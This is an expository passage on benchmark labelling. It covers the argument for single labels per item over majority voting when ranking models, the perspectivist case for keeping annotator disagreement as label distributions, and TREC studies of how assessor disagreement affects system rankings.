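Write c for the share of items that only the worse model gets right. When the models err independently, c = p(1 − p − ε). The better model's accuracy is higher by ε, so it must be the only one right on a share c + ε of the items. A correct label rewards the model that is right, and a wrong label rewards the other one. Therefore

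P(+1) = q(c + ε) + (1 − q)c = qε + p(1 − p − ε)

P(−1) = (1 − q)(c + ε) + qc = (1 − q)ε + p(1 − p − ε)

The expected gap between the two measured accuracies is the first probability minus the second, which is (2q − 1)ε.

With perfect labels (q = 1) the expected gap is ε, and with labels no better than coin flips (q = 0.5) it is zero. Between these values the gap shrinks but keeps its sign, so errors of this kind do not put the worse model ahead on average. The worse model can still score higher by chance, because a test set is only a sample of items, and this is more likely when the gap is smaller. A benchmark builder can reduce that risk with more items or cleaner labels, but both come out of the same budget.

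### Spending 900 labels

Suppose the models' true accuracies are 80% and 85%, each label is right with probability 0.8, and the builder has the budget for 900 labels. With one label per item, the test set has 900 items. On average, only the better model is right on 153 of them and only the worse model is right on 108, a true lead of 45 items. Since a fifth of the labels are wrong, the better model is marked correct on 144 of these 261 items and the worse model on 117, which reduces the lead to 27. The lead has a standard deviation of about 16 across test sets, so its average is about 1.7 standard deviations above zero, and the better model scores higher about 95% of the time.

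The same calculation for three and five votes per item, with the vote's accuracy in place of 0.8, gives the following.

| Labels per item | Items | Accuracy of the merged label | Measured accuracy of the two models | Average lead of the better model, in items | Standard deviation of the lead | Chance that the better model wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 80.0% | 68.0% and 71.0% | 27.0 | 16.1 | 95% |
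| 3 | 300 | 89.6% | 73.8% and 77.7% | 11.9 | 9.3 | 90% |
| 5 | 180 | 94.2% | 76.5% and 80.9% | 8.0 | 7.2 | 87% |

The chances come from a normal approximation that counts a tie as half a win. If a tie counts as a failure, as in Dorner and Hardt, the chances are 95%, 89% and 85%.

Single labels make both measured accuracies at least 12 points lower than the true 80% and 85%. Five votes per item bring them much closer, but raise the risk of picking the wrong model from about 5% to 13%. Even perfect labels on 300 items would not make up for the lost items, since the better model would score higher slightly less than 95% of the time, a little less often than with 900 single labels of which 180 are wrong.

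This also partly answers the demand for reproducible labels. If a second group labelled the same 900 items once each, the two sets of labels would differ on about 32% of them. Both sets would fail a test of agreement, but each would still rank the better model higher about 95% of the time.

For a much smaller gap, 900 labels would be too few, however they were divided among items. A builder needs about 870 single labels to give the better model a 95% chance of winning when it leads by five points, and about 23,600 when it leads by one point (80% against 81%). The required sample grows with the square of 1/ε, where ε is the gap in accuracy, and Hardt's book treats this rule as the key lesson of its chapter on detecting differences. Dorner and Hardt plot the one-point case for a budget of 1,500 labels. By the normal approximation, the better model then wins 66% of the time with one label per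 item, 62% with three and 61% with five. Single labels are still the best choice, but the benchmark would be poor at telling the two models apart.

### Why votes cost more than they add

The better model's chance of winning depends on the ratio of its average lead to the random variation in that lead. The average lead is N(2q − 1)ε. The variation grows with the square root of N. It hardly depends on q, because it comes mostly from how often the two models disagree. The better model's chance of winning therefore depends on N(2q − 1)², so an item with a noisy label is worth about (2q − 1)² of a perfectly labelled item. At q = 0.8 that is 0.36, so 900 such items rank the models about as reliably as 324 perfectly labelled ones.

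Three votes raise the value of an item from 0.36 to 0.63, a 1.74-fold increase for three times the price. Five votes raise it to 0.78, a 2.17-fold increase for five times the price. Value also grows more slowly than price at other values of q. Three votes multiply 2q − 1 by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5, so they multiply the item's value by at most 2.25 and waste at least a quarter of the money. Five votes multiply the value by at most about 3.5.

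According to Dorner and Hardt, voting reduces both the sample size and the information about where the models disagree. In the example, the models disagree on about 261 of the 900 items, but on only about 87 when there are 300 items. Voting makes the labels on those 87 more reliable, but it uses two thirds of the budget on extra labels for items already in the test set, most of which both models answer alike.

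Someone who already had both models could label only the items on which the models disagree, and 900 labels would then be much more informative. Benchmark builders can't do this for models that don't exist yet, so Dorner and Hardt rule out using any information about the particular models.

The quantity (2q − 1)² is also the kappa of two independent annotators when the two categories are equally common, so on these assumptions a builder can use kappa to estimate how many items a test set needs. At a kappa of 0.8, the test set has to be 1.25 times as large as one with perfect labels, and at 0.36 about 2.8 times as large. As long as the errors are random, low agreement means that a benchmark needs more items, but it does not make the benchmark invalid.

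### From a suggestive bound to a proof

The example and the rule of thumb rest on a normal approximation, so they don't prove a general result about models and labels. Dorner and Hardt first tried Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an upper limit on the probability that a sum of independent, bounded quantities falls far from its expected value. Here, the probability that the better model fails to come out ahead is at most exp(−Nμ²/2), where N is the number of items and μ is the expected gap per item. For the budget of 900 labels, this limit is 67% with one label per item, 79% with three and 84% with five. Dorner and Hardt showed that it is always lowest with one label per item.

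But the actual failure rates in the example are about 5%, 11% and 15%, far below the upper limits. The limits are loose because Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that each item moves the lead by at most one point, and doesn't account for the 71% of items on which the models agree and the lead stays the same. A design with a lower limit doesn't necessarily fail less often, because the other design's limit might be looser.

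To settle the matter, they turned to Cramér's theorem, which belongs to the theory of large deviations, the mathematics of very unlikely outcomes. Let x, y and z be the probabilities of +1, −1 and 0, and let S be the better model's lead after N items. For any positive number t, the quantity exp(−tS) is at least 1 whenever S is zero or negative. The probability that S is zero or negative therefore cannot exceed the average of exp(−tS). Because the items are independent, that average is (x·exp(−t) + y·exp(t) + z)^N. It is smallest when exp(t) = √(x/y), which gives

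P(S ≤ 0) ≤ (2√(xy) + z)^N

This is another upper limit, but Cramér's theorem shows that its exponent is correct. As N grows, the logarithm of the failure probability, divided by N, approaches log(2√(xy) + z). The limits for both designs therefore give the right rate of decrease when N is large, and the better design is the one whose failure probability falls faster per label.

In the example, a single label gives x = 0.16, y = 0.13 and z = 0.71, and the rate is about −0.00156 per label. Three votes give x = 0.165, y = 0.125 and the same z. The rate is then −0.00272 per item, but only −0.00091 per label, because each item needs three labels. With five votes, it is −0.00068 per label. To reach the same very small probability of failure, a builder needs about 1.7 times as many labels with three votes per item as with single labels, and about 2.3 times as many with five.

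The general proof follows the two rates as q changes. At q = 0.5 every label is a coin flip, and so is a vote among the labels, so both rates are zero. Dorner and Hardt differentiate the difference between the rates with respect to q and show that it always moves in favour of the single label as q rises. They extend the argument to models whose errors are correlated with each other and with the annotators' errors.

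Cramér's theorem describes what happens as the number of items grows, so Dorner and Hardt's theorem shows only that single labels are better above some budget, and that budget may vary by case. In one of their examples (classifier accuracies of 70% and 80%, label accuracy 0.75), the rates alone are enough to prove that one label per item is better than three once the budget reaches about 1,800 labels.

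For smaller budgets they relied on computation. They varied five probabilities between 0.5 and 1 in steps of 0.01: the worse model's accuracy, the better model's accuracy on the items the worse one gets right and on those it gets wrong, and the label's accuracy when only the better model is right and when only the worse one is. They combined these with test sets of 1 to 1,001 items and with three or eleven votes per item, and calculated the exact chance of a correct ranking for nearly five billion settings. Wherever their assumptions held, collecting one label per item did at least as well as spending the same number of labels on fewer items. The only exceptions were differences of around one part in a trillion where both designs almost certainly succeed, which they attributed to rounding error. They conjecture that one label per item is the better choice at every budget. The search is strong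 evidence for this but not a proof, because it covers only a grid of values.

The advantage of single labels grows when a benchmark has to pick the best of many models. The chance that some rival beats the best model is at most the sum of each rival's chance, and each chance falls exponentially with the number of labels. Dorner and Hardt consider a case where the rivals have accuracy 0.75, the best model is ten points ahead, label accuracy is 0.75, and the builder accepts a 5% risk of failure. With 1,500 single labels, the rate from Cramér's theorem guarantees a correct winner among more than 17 models. With three votes per item, the same formula guarantees this for only about three models, and Hoeffding's inequality cannot guarantee it for even two.

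### What the theorem assumes

Real annotators find some items harder than others, and so do models. Dorner and Hardt therefore allow the label accuracy to differ between the items that only the better model gets right and the items that only the worse model gets right. If those items make up shares a and b of the test set, and the label accuracies on them are q₁ and q₂, the expected gap is

(2q₁ − 1)a − (2q₂ − 1)b

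Their first assumption is that q₁ is at least as large as q₂, meaning that labels are at least as accurate on items where only the better model is right as on items where only the worse model is right. Since the better model is right more often, a is larger than b, so under this assumption the gap is certain to be positive.

They give a reason to expect this. Suppose the better model is right on everything except the hardest tenth of the items, and the worse model guesses. The items that only the worse model gets right then all come from the hardest tenth, where annotators also make the most mistakes. The assumption could fail if the worse model had trained on part of the test set and learned to repeat its wrong labels. The expected gap can then be negative. In that case, labeling more items once each makes the wrong ranking more certain, while a vote among several labels per item may correct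 it. In the grid search, one label still did better in two thirds of the settings that broke this assumption, though the share slowly fell as q₂ rose.

The second assumption concerns variation in label accuracy within each kind of item, which makes votes less useful. In the simple model with independent errors, this variation only strengthens the case for single labels, because Dorner and Hardt's calculations assume equal accuracy and so overstate the benefit of votes. With correlated errors, it can weaken that case. Wrong labels lower the worse model's score on the items that only it gets right, which helps keep the better model ahead. If voting improved the labels everywhere except on those items, it would have an advantage that the calculation leaves out. The assumption is that variation reduces the accuracy of votes on those items by at most a/b times as much as on the items that only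 the better model gets right. For three votes, Dorner and Hardt expect this to hold whenever label accuracy varies about equally in the two groups.

Both conditions are plausible, but the builder of a new test set can't check either one, because they depend on the errors of models that people will compare later.

The definition of a correct label matters at least as much. Dorner and Hardt define it as the answer that most of the annotator population would give if everybody labelled the item. If most annotators read sarcastic film reviews literally, the literal reading counts as correct, and the theorem is about which model agrees with the majority more often. The theorem therefore doesn't help anyone who doubts the annotators as a group. Collecting several votes per item can't correct a shared misreading either, so this problem doesn't favour votes over single labels. Better instructions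 or more expert annotators might help.

### When to buy more than one label

Dorner and Hardt recommend single labels as a general rule, with three exceptions. One is a benchmark meant to measure a model's accuracy precisely, since single labels bias the score. A builder who knows q can correct the score for random label errors by subtracting 1 − q from the measured accuracy and dividing by 2q − 1. In the example, (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6 recovers the true accuracy of 0.80. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in q, and a builder who took q to be 0.78 instead of 0.80 would put the two models at about 82% and 87.5%. The correction also fails if the label errors follow a pattern that the model shares.

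They also make an exception when unlabelled items are expensive, for example when experts have to write each question, because the theorem treats new items as free. If a builder has only 300 items and can't get more, collecting three votes on each instead of one raises the better model's chance of winning from 83% to 90%. The remaining exception is when there is good reason to think that one of the assumptions fails, though they say single labels can often be preferable even then. They offer an online calculator that gives the exact probabilities for a builder's own numbers.

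They still advise builders to measure agreement by collecting several labels on a small sample of items before the main labelling begins. This shows where the task is ambiguous and how the annotators' identity affects their answers. The builder can then revise the instructions and choose annotators so that the typical label matches what the benchmark is meant to test, if necessary by sending items to people with the relevant expertise. The builder should move to one label per item only after that. The small sample would also give an estimate of q, because two independent annotators of accuracy q agree on a share q² + (1 − q)² of the items.

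This is close to what Carletta wanted from agreement, which was a test of whether people can apply the written instructions. The disagreement is about the labels collected after the pilot. People who want each label to be dependable can take good agreement on the pilot as a reason to trust the gold labels. Dorner and Hardt need only labels that are right more often than wrong, with errors that don't favor the worse model, and they would spend the rest of the money on more items.

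When a dataset already has several labels per item, advocates of single labels don't consider merging them wasteful, because the money has already been spent. They ask dataset builders to release every annotator's labels if privacy allows. If only the majority label is published, nobody else can study the disagreements or merge the labels in another way.

Labels from a language model could in principle stretch a labelling budget, but Hardt expects limited help from them. Models that judge other models favour themselves, and researchers need some human labels to correct for that. According to his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

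### Questions the proof leaves open

Dorner and Hardt left three problems to future work: small budgets, tasks with more than two classes, and better ways to decide which items need a second label. No later paper seems to have solved any of them.

Proving the conjecture for small budgets probably requires different mathematics, because the bounds from Cramér's theorem are loose when there are few items. In the example, the bound on the failure rate for 900 single labels is 25%, while the true rate is about 5%.

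The restriction to two classes excludes ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and many other benchmarks, but it covers a common kind of modern labelling, in which people choose the better of two answers from a language model and developers use the choices to train it. With more classes, both models being compared can be wrong in different ways, and a wrong label may match neither. Dorner and Hardt think voting might then be competitive in some cases, because the most common label can be right even if no label has a majority.

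When comparing two models, labeling K items once each is at least as good as labeling one item K times in the extreme case where annotators' mistakes are so scattered that a wrong label never matches either model's answer. An item then helps to separate the models only if its label is right. If each label is right with probability q, single labels on K items give Kq correct labels on average. K votes on one item can give a correct label only if at least one annotator is right, and the probability of that is at most Kq. The comparison is harder when annotators' mistakes cluster on a few plausible classes that the models also confuse, and the answer may then depend on the details of the voting rule.

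The best-known way to reduce the number of votes is to collect two labels per item and add a third only if they differ. At q = 0.8 this takes 2.32 labels per item on average and gives the same merged accuracy as three votes, 89.6%. With 900 labels, it covers about 388 items, and the better model wins about 93% of the time, compared with 90% when every item gets three labels and 95% when every item gets one. By the same approximation, tie-breaking is less effective than single labels at every value of q in the simple model with independent errors. It comes closest when labels are barely better than chance, where it is about nine tenths as effective as the same number of single labels. Schemes that also account for item difficulty or annotator reliability might do better, but Dorner and Hardt note that they are harder to run and analyse.

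## The case for recording disagreement instead of voting it away

The arguments for high agreement and for single labels both assume that each item has one correct label. Artstein and Poesio want annotators to converge on that label, and Dorner and Hardt accept some labeling mistakes because the mistakes matter less over many items. Other researchers think that many items have no single correct label. If half of a group of careful readers find a comment insulting and half don't, these researchers want the benchmark to record the split and test whether models can predict it.

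Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, made an early case for recording disagreement. They drew up seven "myths" of annotation from their work asking workers which relation a medical sentence expresses between two terms, for instance whether a drug treats a disease or causes it. One myth is "one is enough", the belief that an item needs only one annotator. At the time, often more than 90% of the items in a dataset had only one. Aroyo and Welty objected that one annotator, even a careful one, can't report every popular reading of a sentence, and some of their sentences had five or six. In their experiments, the spread of answers over a batch of sentences stabilized at 15 to 20 workers per sentence and changed little as more were added, up to 50.

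Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible variation in labels, which arises because an item is ambiguous, people's views differ, or several answers are right. Plank keeps the word "error" for things like lapses of attention, and avoids "disagreement" because it suggests that the competing answers can't all be right.

The wider programme is called perspectivism. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) distinguish a weak form, in which builders collect many labels and then merge them, from a strong form, in which they keep every label through training and testing. ImageNet's voting would count as weak perspectivism, so the dispute is about the strong form, which is still a minority practice. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed research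 published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025 and called it a fallacy to treat disagreement as technical noise.

### Why people label the same item differently

Bowman and Dahl blamed unreliable labels on carelessness, vague instructions and ambiguous items. Perspectivists add that annotators also disagree because they hold different values.

- **Slips.** Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, monitored their workers with easy items on which more than 95% of an earlier group had agreed. Workers who had passed a screening test still missed about 8% of them.
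- **Vague instructions.** Workers who label images disagree about whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird, according to Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*.
- **Ambiguous items.** One of Aroyo and Welty's sentences says that when antibiotics were scarce in World War II, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. A reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't say so, and workers disagreed. On a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, they all chose "treats".
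- **Differing values.** People who label hate speech disagree partly because they disagree about the subject. Fleisig and colleagues report that a rater's opinion on whether toxic content online is a problem helps a great deal in predicting that rater's labels.

Suppose five people split three to two on one item of each of the four kinds. A majority vote gives each item a single gold label and discards the two dissenting answers, although the four items call for different responses. Bowman and Dahl's remedies, such as collecting more votes to correct slips and rewording vague instructions, don't help when people's values differ, because no instruction can settle what counts as hateful without taking a side.

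Instructions that settle disputed cases do raise agreement, but Aroyo and Welty deny that such instructions improve the labels. They cite a 2002 guide that told annotators to treat geographic relations as static. Under that rule, annotators would label Monica Lewinsky as located in the capital even if the sentence says she has come somewhere else to get away from the chaos there.

Merging annotations can produce a label that most annotators did not choose. GoEmotions, a 2020 dataset, has 58,000 Reddit comments tagged with 28 categories of emotion. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski describes one comment that five annotators tagged in five ways. One chose excitement and joy, one approval and relief, one admiration, one gratitude, and one approval and desire. The builders kept any tag that at least two people had chosen, so the comment's only label is "approval",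 which three of the five had not picked.

### A hundred labels per item

Nie and colleagues built ChaosNLI, the best-known dataset of this kind, by collecting 100 new labels for each of 4,645 existing items. Of these, 3,113 came from SNLI and MNLI, where annotators decide whether a statement is definitely correct given a context, definitely incorrect, or neither. From these two datasets, Nie and colleagues took only items on which exactly three of the five original annotators had chosen the gold label. The other 1,532 items are the whole development set of αNLI, in which people pick the likelier of two explanations for how one situation led to another.

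The new majority label differed from the old gold label on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. These items were selected as the most doubtful, and the changes affect about 4% and 5% of the full development sets, which have roughly 10,000 items each. The αNLI items were not selected this way and originally had one label each. The majority of 100 labels differed from that single label on 11% of items, which would put q, the accuracy of one label, at about 0.89 if the majority is taken as correct.

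Some of the changes look like corrections. In one item, a woman is on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators said that this was definitely correct, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose "neither". But in another item, a person glides under a huge parachute at sunrise, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. The original gold label was "definitely correct", by three votes to two. The new annotators split 50 to 50, which suggests that the original label depended on which five people had answered.

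Nie and colleagues also tested leading language models of 2020, including BERT and RoBERTa. The models gave probabilities that did not match the spread of human answers. They were almost perfect on items with high agreement but barely beat random guessing on items with low agreement, which accounted for most of their common errors. Higher accuracy on the low-agreement items may mean only that a model has become better at predicting how five particular people voted.

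DICES, which Google Research released in 2023, applies the same approach to safety by having raters judge conversations, some of them with harmful content. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used a version with 990 items, each judged safe or unsafe by at least 58 people and typically by about 70. Kohli trained one model on the majority label alone and another on the share of raters who chose each label. Across items, the first model's uncertainty had a correlation of 0.44 with the raters' disagreement, and the second model's had a correlation of 0.77. The majority label left out much of the information about which conversations people dispute.

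### Scoring a model against the spread of answers

To use such data as a test, a builder compares two distributions for each item: the share of raters who chose each label, and the probability the model gives to each label. A simple measure of the difference is total variation:

TV = ½ × the sum, over all labels, of |share of raters − model's probability|

The total variation distance between the raters' label distribution and the model's is 0 when the two match and 1 when they don't overlap. It equals the smallest share of raters who would have to change their answers for the two to match. With only two labels, it is the absolute difference between the share of raters who chose one label and the model's probability for that label.

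Suppose 55% of a large group of raters call one comment toxic and 95% call another toxic. Majority voting gives both comments the gold label "toxic", so the label doesn't record how much the raters disagreed.

| | Raters | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the first comment is toxic | 55% | 95% | 55% | 45% |
| Probability that the second comment is toxic | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
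| Accuracy against the gold labels | | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Average total variation | | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 |

Accuracy ranks A and B equally and C last. Total variation ranks A last, because A's confidence is the same for the disputed comment as for the clear one. Which ranking is better depends on what the model is for. A website that must either delete a comment or leave it up would make the same decisions with A and B. But if moderators want to review disputed comments themselves, A is useless for finding them.

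The first comment's gold label is also fragile. A panel of five raters drawn from this group would vote "not toxic" 41% of the time on the first comment and about once in 900 times on the second. In Dorner and Hardt's terms, q is 0.55 for the first comment, so a label on it is worth about a hundredth of a perfect label for ranking two models. Their theorem is about which model agrees with the majority more often, and perspectivists think that is the wrong question for such an item.

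Total variation needs many labels per item. If a population is evenly split and a model predicts an even split, its average total variation should be 0, but it would be about 0.19 when measured against samples of five raters and about 0.04 against samples of 100. With one label per item, the measure favors overconfident models. On the first comment, a model that correctly predicts 55% would average 0.495, while one that is certain of "toxic" would average 0.45 and appear better.

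Researchers more often use other measures. For each label, the Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplies the share of raters who chose it by the logarithm of that share divided by the model's probability, then sums the results. A model scores very badly if it gives almost no probability to an answer that many people chose. Entropy correlation, which Kohli used on DICES, measures only whether the model is more uncertain on the items that divide people. These measures have been slow to spread. Plank found in 2022 that most papers proposing ways to learn from label variation still scored their models against gold labels, and Fleisig and colleagues made the same complaint in 2024. More recent work does use distributions as the target. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses ChaosNLI to compare models' probabilities with human answers, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges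 Worth?* (2026) compares panels of language models with a distribution of human labels instead of a hidden true label.

Kohli measured how many labels two of these measures need. Kohli trained a small language model on ChaosNLI items with labels from 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 annotators, and compared each version with one trained only on majority labels. For each number of annotators, the table gives the improvement over majority labels as a share of the improvement with all 100.

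| Labels per training item | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

The divergence depends mostly on the share of the most common answer, which a few people's labels are enough to estimate. Entropy also depends on how the less common answers are split, which takes more people to estimate. The same pattern appeared in the DICES data, where three labels achieved 90% of the improvement in divergence and 62% of the improvement in entropy.

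These are training labels, and Kohli always tested against all 100 annotators, so the table doesn't show how many labels a test item needs. Kohli's comparison of disagreement measured from a few labels with disagreement measured from 100 is more relevant to that question. The correlation was only 0.44 with three labels, rising to 0.74 with ten and 0.85 with twenty. The usual three labels per item therefore don't reliably show which items divide people.

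### When one person has two answers

Even a distribution of labels can leave out answers that raters would accept. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that one rater may consider several answers reasonable, which they call rating indeterminacy, but that most labelling tasks force the rater to choose one.

Of the raters who judged the comment that 55% called toxic, perhaps 55% are sure it is toxic and 45% are sure it isn't. Or perhaps 10% are sure it is toxic, and the other 90% think either answer is defensible and choose at random. Both groups would produce about 55 toxic votes in 100, but the raters in the second group hardly disagree. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, nobody can recover the underlying opinions from forced choices unless the task tells raters what to do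 when several answers fit, for instance by offering "maybe" and telling them to choose it in that case.

They tested the effect on language models that rate other systems' output in place of people. Using eight commercial models and eleven rating tasks, they compared two ways of choosing a judge. One favored models that agreed with forced-choice ratings, and the other favored models that agreed with ratings in which people could mark every answer they found reasonable. On a toxic-comment task, the forced-choice method ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first and Mistral Small seventh of eight. When raters could mark several answers, Mistral Small came first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30% less consistent with the human decisions than Mistral Small was. Comparing whole distributions of forced choices did not solve the problem. So a builder who wants to record disagreement should think about the answer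 options before paying for a hundred raters.

### Telling error from opinion

If disagreement may be legitimate, low agreement no longer shows that workers were careless, and without voting, careless labels stay in the data. For ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues screened workers using easy items with known answers. For the SNLI and MNLI items, about 40% of workers failed an opening test of five such items. Those who passed got 10 to 12 more as training, and after that about one item in ten was a hidden check. Workers could not continue if their accuracy on the checks fell below 75% or they missed four in a row.

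This works well against people who aren't trying, but it leaves ordinary mistakes in the data. If careful workers get about 8% of easy items wrong, mistakes alone would produce roughly a 93 to 7 split. The seven people who thought the woman with headphones was definitely listening to music may have misread the item, or they may have reasoned that people wear headphones for music. The labels don't show which, and a model that ignores those seven answers is penalized 0.07 in total variation either way. A 50–50 split is much stronger evidence of real variation.

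Aroyo and Welty instead flagged workers who regularly disagreed with the crowd and rarely agreed with any other worker. They first set aside the least clear sentences so that workers weren't penalized for being given them. With this rule, the only member of a minority group in a pool of raters could still be mistaken for a careless worker when rating comments about that group. Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking whether raters agree with their own earlier answers, a test that someone with an unusual but consistent opinion would pass.

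### Whose answers count

A distribution of labels reflects the people who gave them, so collecting more labels from a skewed pool of annotators doesn't remove the skew. Fleisig and colleagues note that American workers on Mechanical Turk are younger and more often white than the US population, and that merged labels agree more with white annotators than with others. Keeping all the labels preserves minority answers that a majority vote would discard, but it doesn't correct a group's underrepresentation among the annotators.

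Suppose a comment insults a group that makes up 20% of the raters, and 95% of that group call it toxic, compared with 45% of everyone else. Overall, 55% of raters call it toxic. If the benchmark's builder had recruited equal numbers from both groups, the share would be 70%, and a model that predicted 55% would look wrong by 15 points. Neither mix is naturally the right one, so the builder has to decide whether the benchmark should represent the general public, the site's users or the people such comments are about.

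Fleisig and colleagues want builders to make that choice openly. They describe a range from "democratic" labelling, where every rater counts equally, to "expert-driven" labelling, where only informed people count, and they treat lived experience as a kind of expertise. They also want builders to say which answers are unacceptable. A painting of a bird may reasonably be labelled "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Taking a majority vote also involves these choices, but they go unstated, which makes them hard to contest. This is a good reply, but it leaves the builder with a hard political decision, and demographic quotas will settle only part of it. Fleisig and colleagues report that race helps to predict labels of hate speech, while gender and education do not.

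### What it costs

ChaosNLI contains 464,500 labels. At up to 50 cents for ten labels, the workers would have earned at most about $23,000 in total, which is modest for a research project. But the same number of labels could have covered 464,500 separate items, and collecting a hundred per item is not feasible when each label requires a doctor's time. Basile and colleagues list cost first among the drawbacks of their own approach. Kohli adds that extra labels are wasted on items where everybody agrees, so it made sense for Nie and colleagues to choose the SNLI and MNLI items on which five people had already disagreed.

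Label smoothing is one way to avoid the cost of softened labels, since it needs no extra annotators. It trains a model on the gold label mixed with a little of every other label. In Kohli's tests, smoothing reduced the divergence between the model's answers and people's from 0.226 to 0.175 at best, while training on the real distributions of people's labels reduced it to 0.136. Smoothing didn't help the model identify which items divide people, because it adds the same uncertainty to every item.

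For ranking models, a different scoring rule can avoid much of the expense. Let h be the share of raters who would say yes to an item and p the model's probability of a yes. If the builder collects one label, counts it as 1 or 0, and takes the squared difference from p, the average result is

(p − h)² + h(1 − h)

The second term is the same for every model. So with enough items, the model whose probabilities have the smallest average squared difference from the raters' shares gets the best average score, even with one label per item. On the 55% comment, model A would average 0.41 and model B 0.25. A builder can therefore reward models for predicting disagreement and still collect single labels, which makes this position more compatible with Dorner and Hardt's than it first appears. But single labels can't show which items people dispute or be used to study why.

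### Items that do have a right answer

Plank accepts that a single gold label makes sense when people largely agree on the answer. Plank's examples are the capital of Italy, whether "learn" is a verb, and whether an image contains a bird. But people do disagree about pictures of birds, so it is hard to tell which questions need only one label.

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that people construct every ground truth, the data that researchers treat as correct. In one of their examples, a widely used dataset of mushrooms labelled edible or poisonous, the creators took the labels from a field guide and put every species of unknown edibility under "poisonous", so the dataset no longer shows which species those were. In another, researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. When they merged the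 types into five, a new model reached 92%. Which set of categories is correct depends on what the map is for. Högberg and colleagues recommend that builders document such choices and test models against several ground truths. They concede that this takes work, but think that nobody can use the labels properly without it.

Aroyo and Welty's examples show that people choose the categories, but not that the answer within a category is a matter of opinion. Once "poisonous" is defined as harmful to eat, whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on its chemistry, not on how raters vote. Their claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" confuses the choice of categories with the answers within them. If 40% of raters say that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the rest say Canberra, a model that gives Canberra a probability of 100% is right, yet its total variation distance from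 the raters' answers is 0.40.

Basile and colleagues extend perspectivism to medicine, its hardest case, and cite a kappa of 0.25 among pathologists grading slides of ovarian tumours. A spread of grades is useful to a doctor because it shows that the slide is difficult. But a grade is supposed to help predict how the disease will develop, so some pathologists may turn out to be right and others wrong. Basile and colleagues also warn that on complex cases most raters can be wrong and the real experts in the minority. Recording every grade preserves the experts' answer, which a vote would discard, but a benchmark that scores models against the distribution of grades still rewards them for sharing the majority's mistake.

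## Do model rankings stay the same when labels are noisy or redone?

The three positions differ first on how much a ranking depends on who supplied the labels. If the ranking hardly changes when other people label the items, cheap labels with low agreement are good enough for a benchmark that exists to rank models. Some researchers have tested this by having new people judge the same items, which changes only the labels. Others have built a new test set and compared the rankings on the old and new sets. That changes the items too, so it reveals less about the effect of changing annotators.

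### Search systems and their assessors

The oldest evidence comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems. In TREC, an evaluation series run by the US standards institute NIST, research groups test their systems on a shared set of documents and topics. Each topic briefly states what somebody wants to find. The organisers pool the documents that the systems ranked highest, and human assessors judge which are relevant. One assessor usually judges all the documents for a topic, so this field relied on single labels long before Dorner and Hardt defended them.

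Critics objected that relevance is a matter of opinion. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) tested whether such differences of opinion change comparisons between retrieval systems. For each of 48 topics from the fourth TREC, the person who wrote the topic was the original assessor. Two more assessors then judged up to 200 of the documents this person had found relevant and 200 of the others. Their overlap with the original assessor, meaning the number of documents both called relevant divided by the number at least one called relevant, was 0.42 for one and 0.49 for the other.

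*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) points out that these figures overstate agreement. The sample held over 90% of the documents that the original assessor had called relevant but only about 14% of the rest, so it left out many documents that a second assessor would have called relevant. The estimated overlaps for the whole pool are lower, at 0.30 and 0.35. The original assessor and the first alternative agreed on 91% of the pooled documents, but mainly because both judged 87% of them not relevant. The alternative confirmed only about half of the documents the original had called relevant. These proportions give a kappa of about 0.44, well below the thresholds linguists use.

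Three assessors judged each of the 48 topics, so choosing one assessor per topic gives 3^48 possible full sets of labels. Voorhees ranked the systems with a sample of these sets and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.938, according to NIST, so about 3% of the pairs changed order. That would be about 16 of the 528 pairs among the 33 systems that searched the full collection. Other query sets, scoring measures and groups of assessors gave similar results, as did judgments that merged several people's opinions.

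An assessor who is strict about a topic lowers every system's score on it, and averaging over 48 topics removes much of the effect of individual taste. Absolute scores still change with the assessor, and Voorhees calls them "not meaningful" in her lecture slides, *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*. She also accepts that relevance is highly subjective and that one assessor's judgments vary over time, so her result doesn't depend on treating disagreement as error. This matters for the argument with perspectivists. Genuine differences of opinion don't change a ranking as long as they don't favor some systems over others. A system could still rank well on average while serving one group of users badly.

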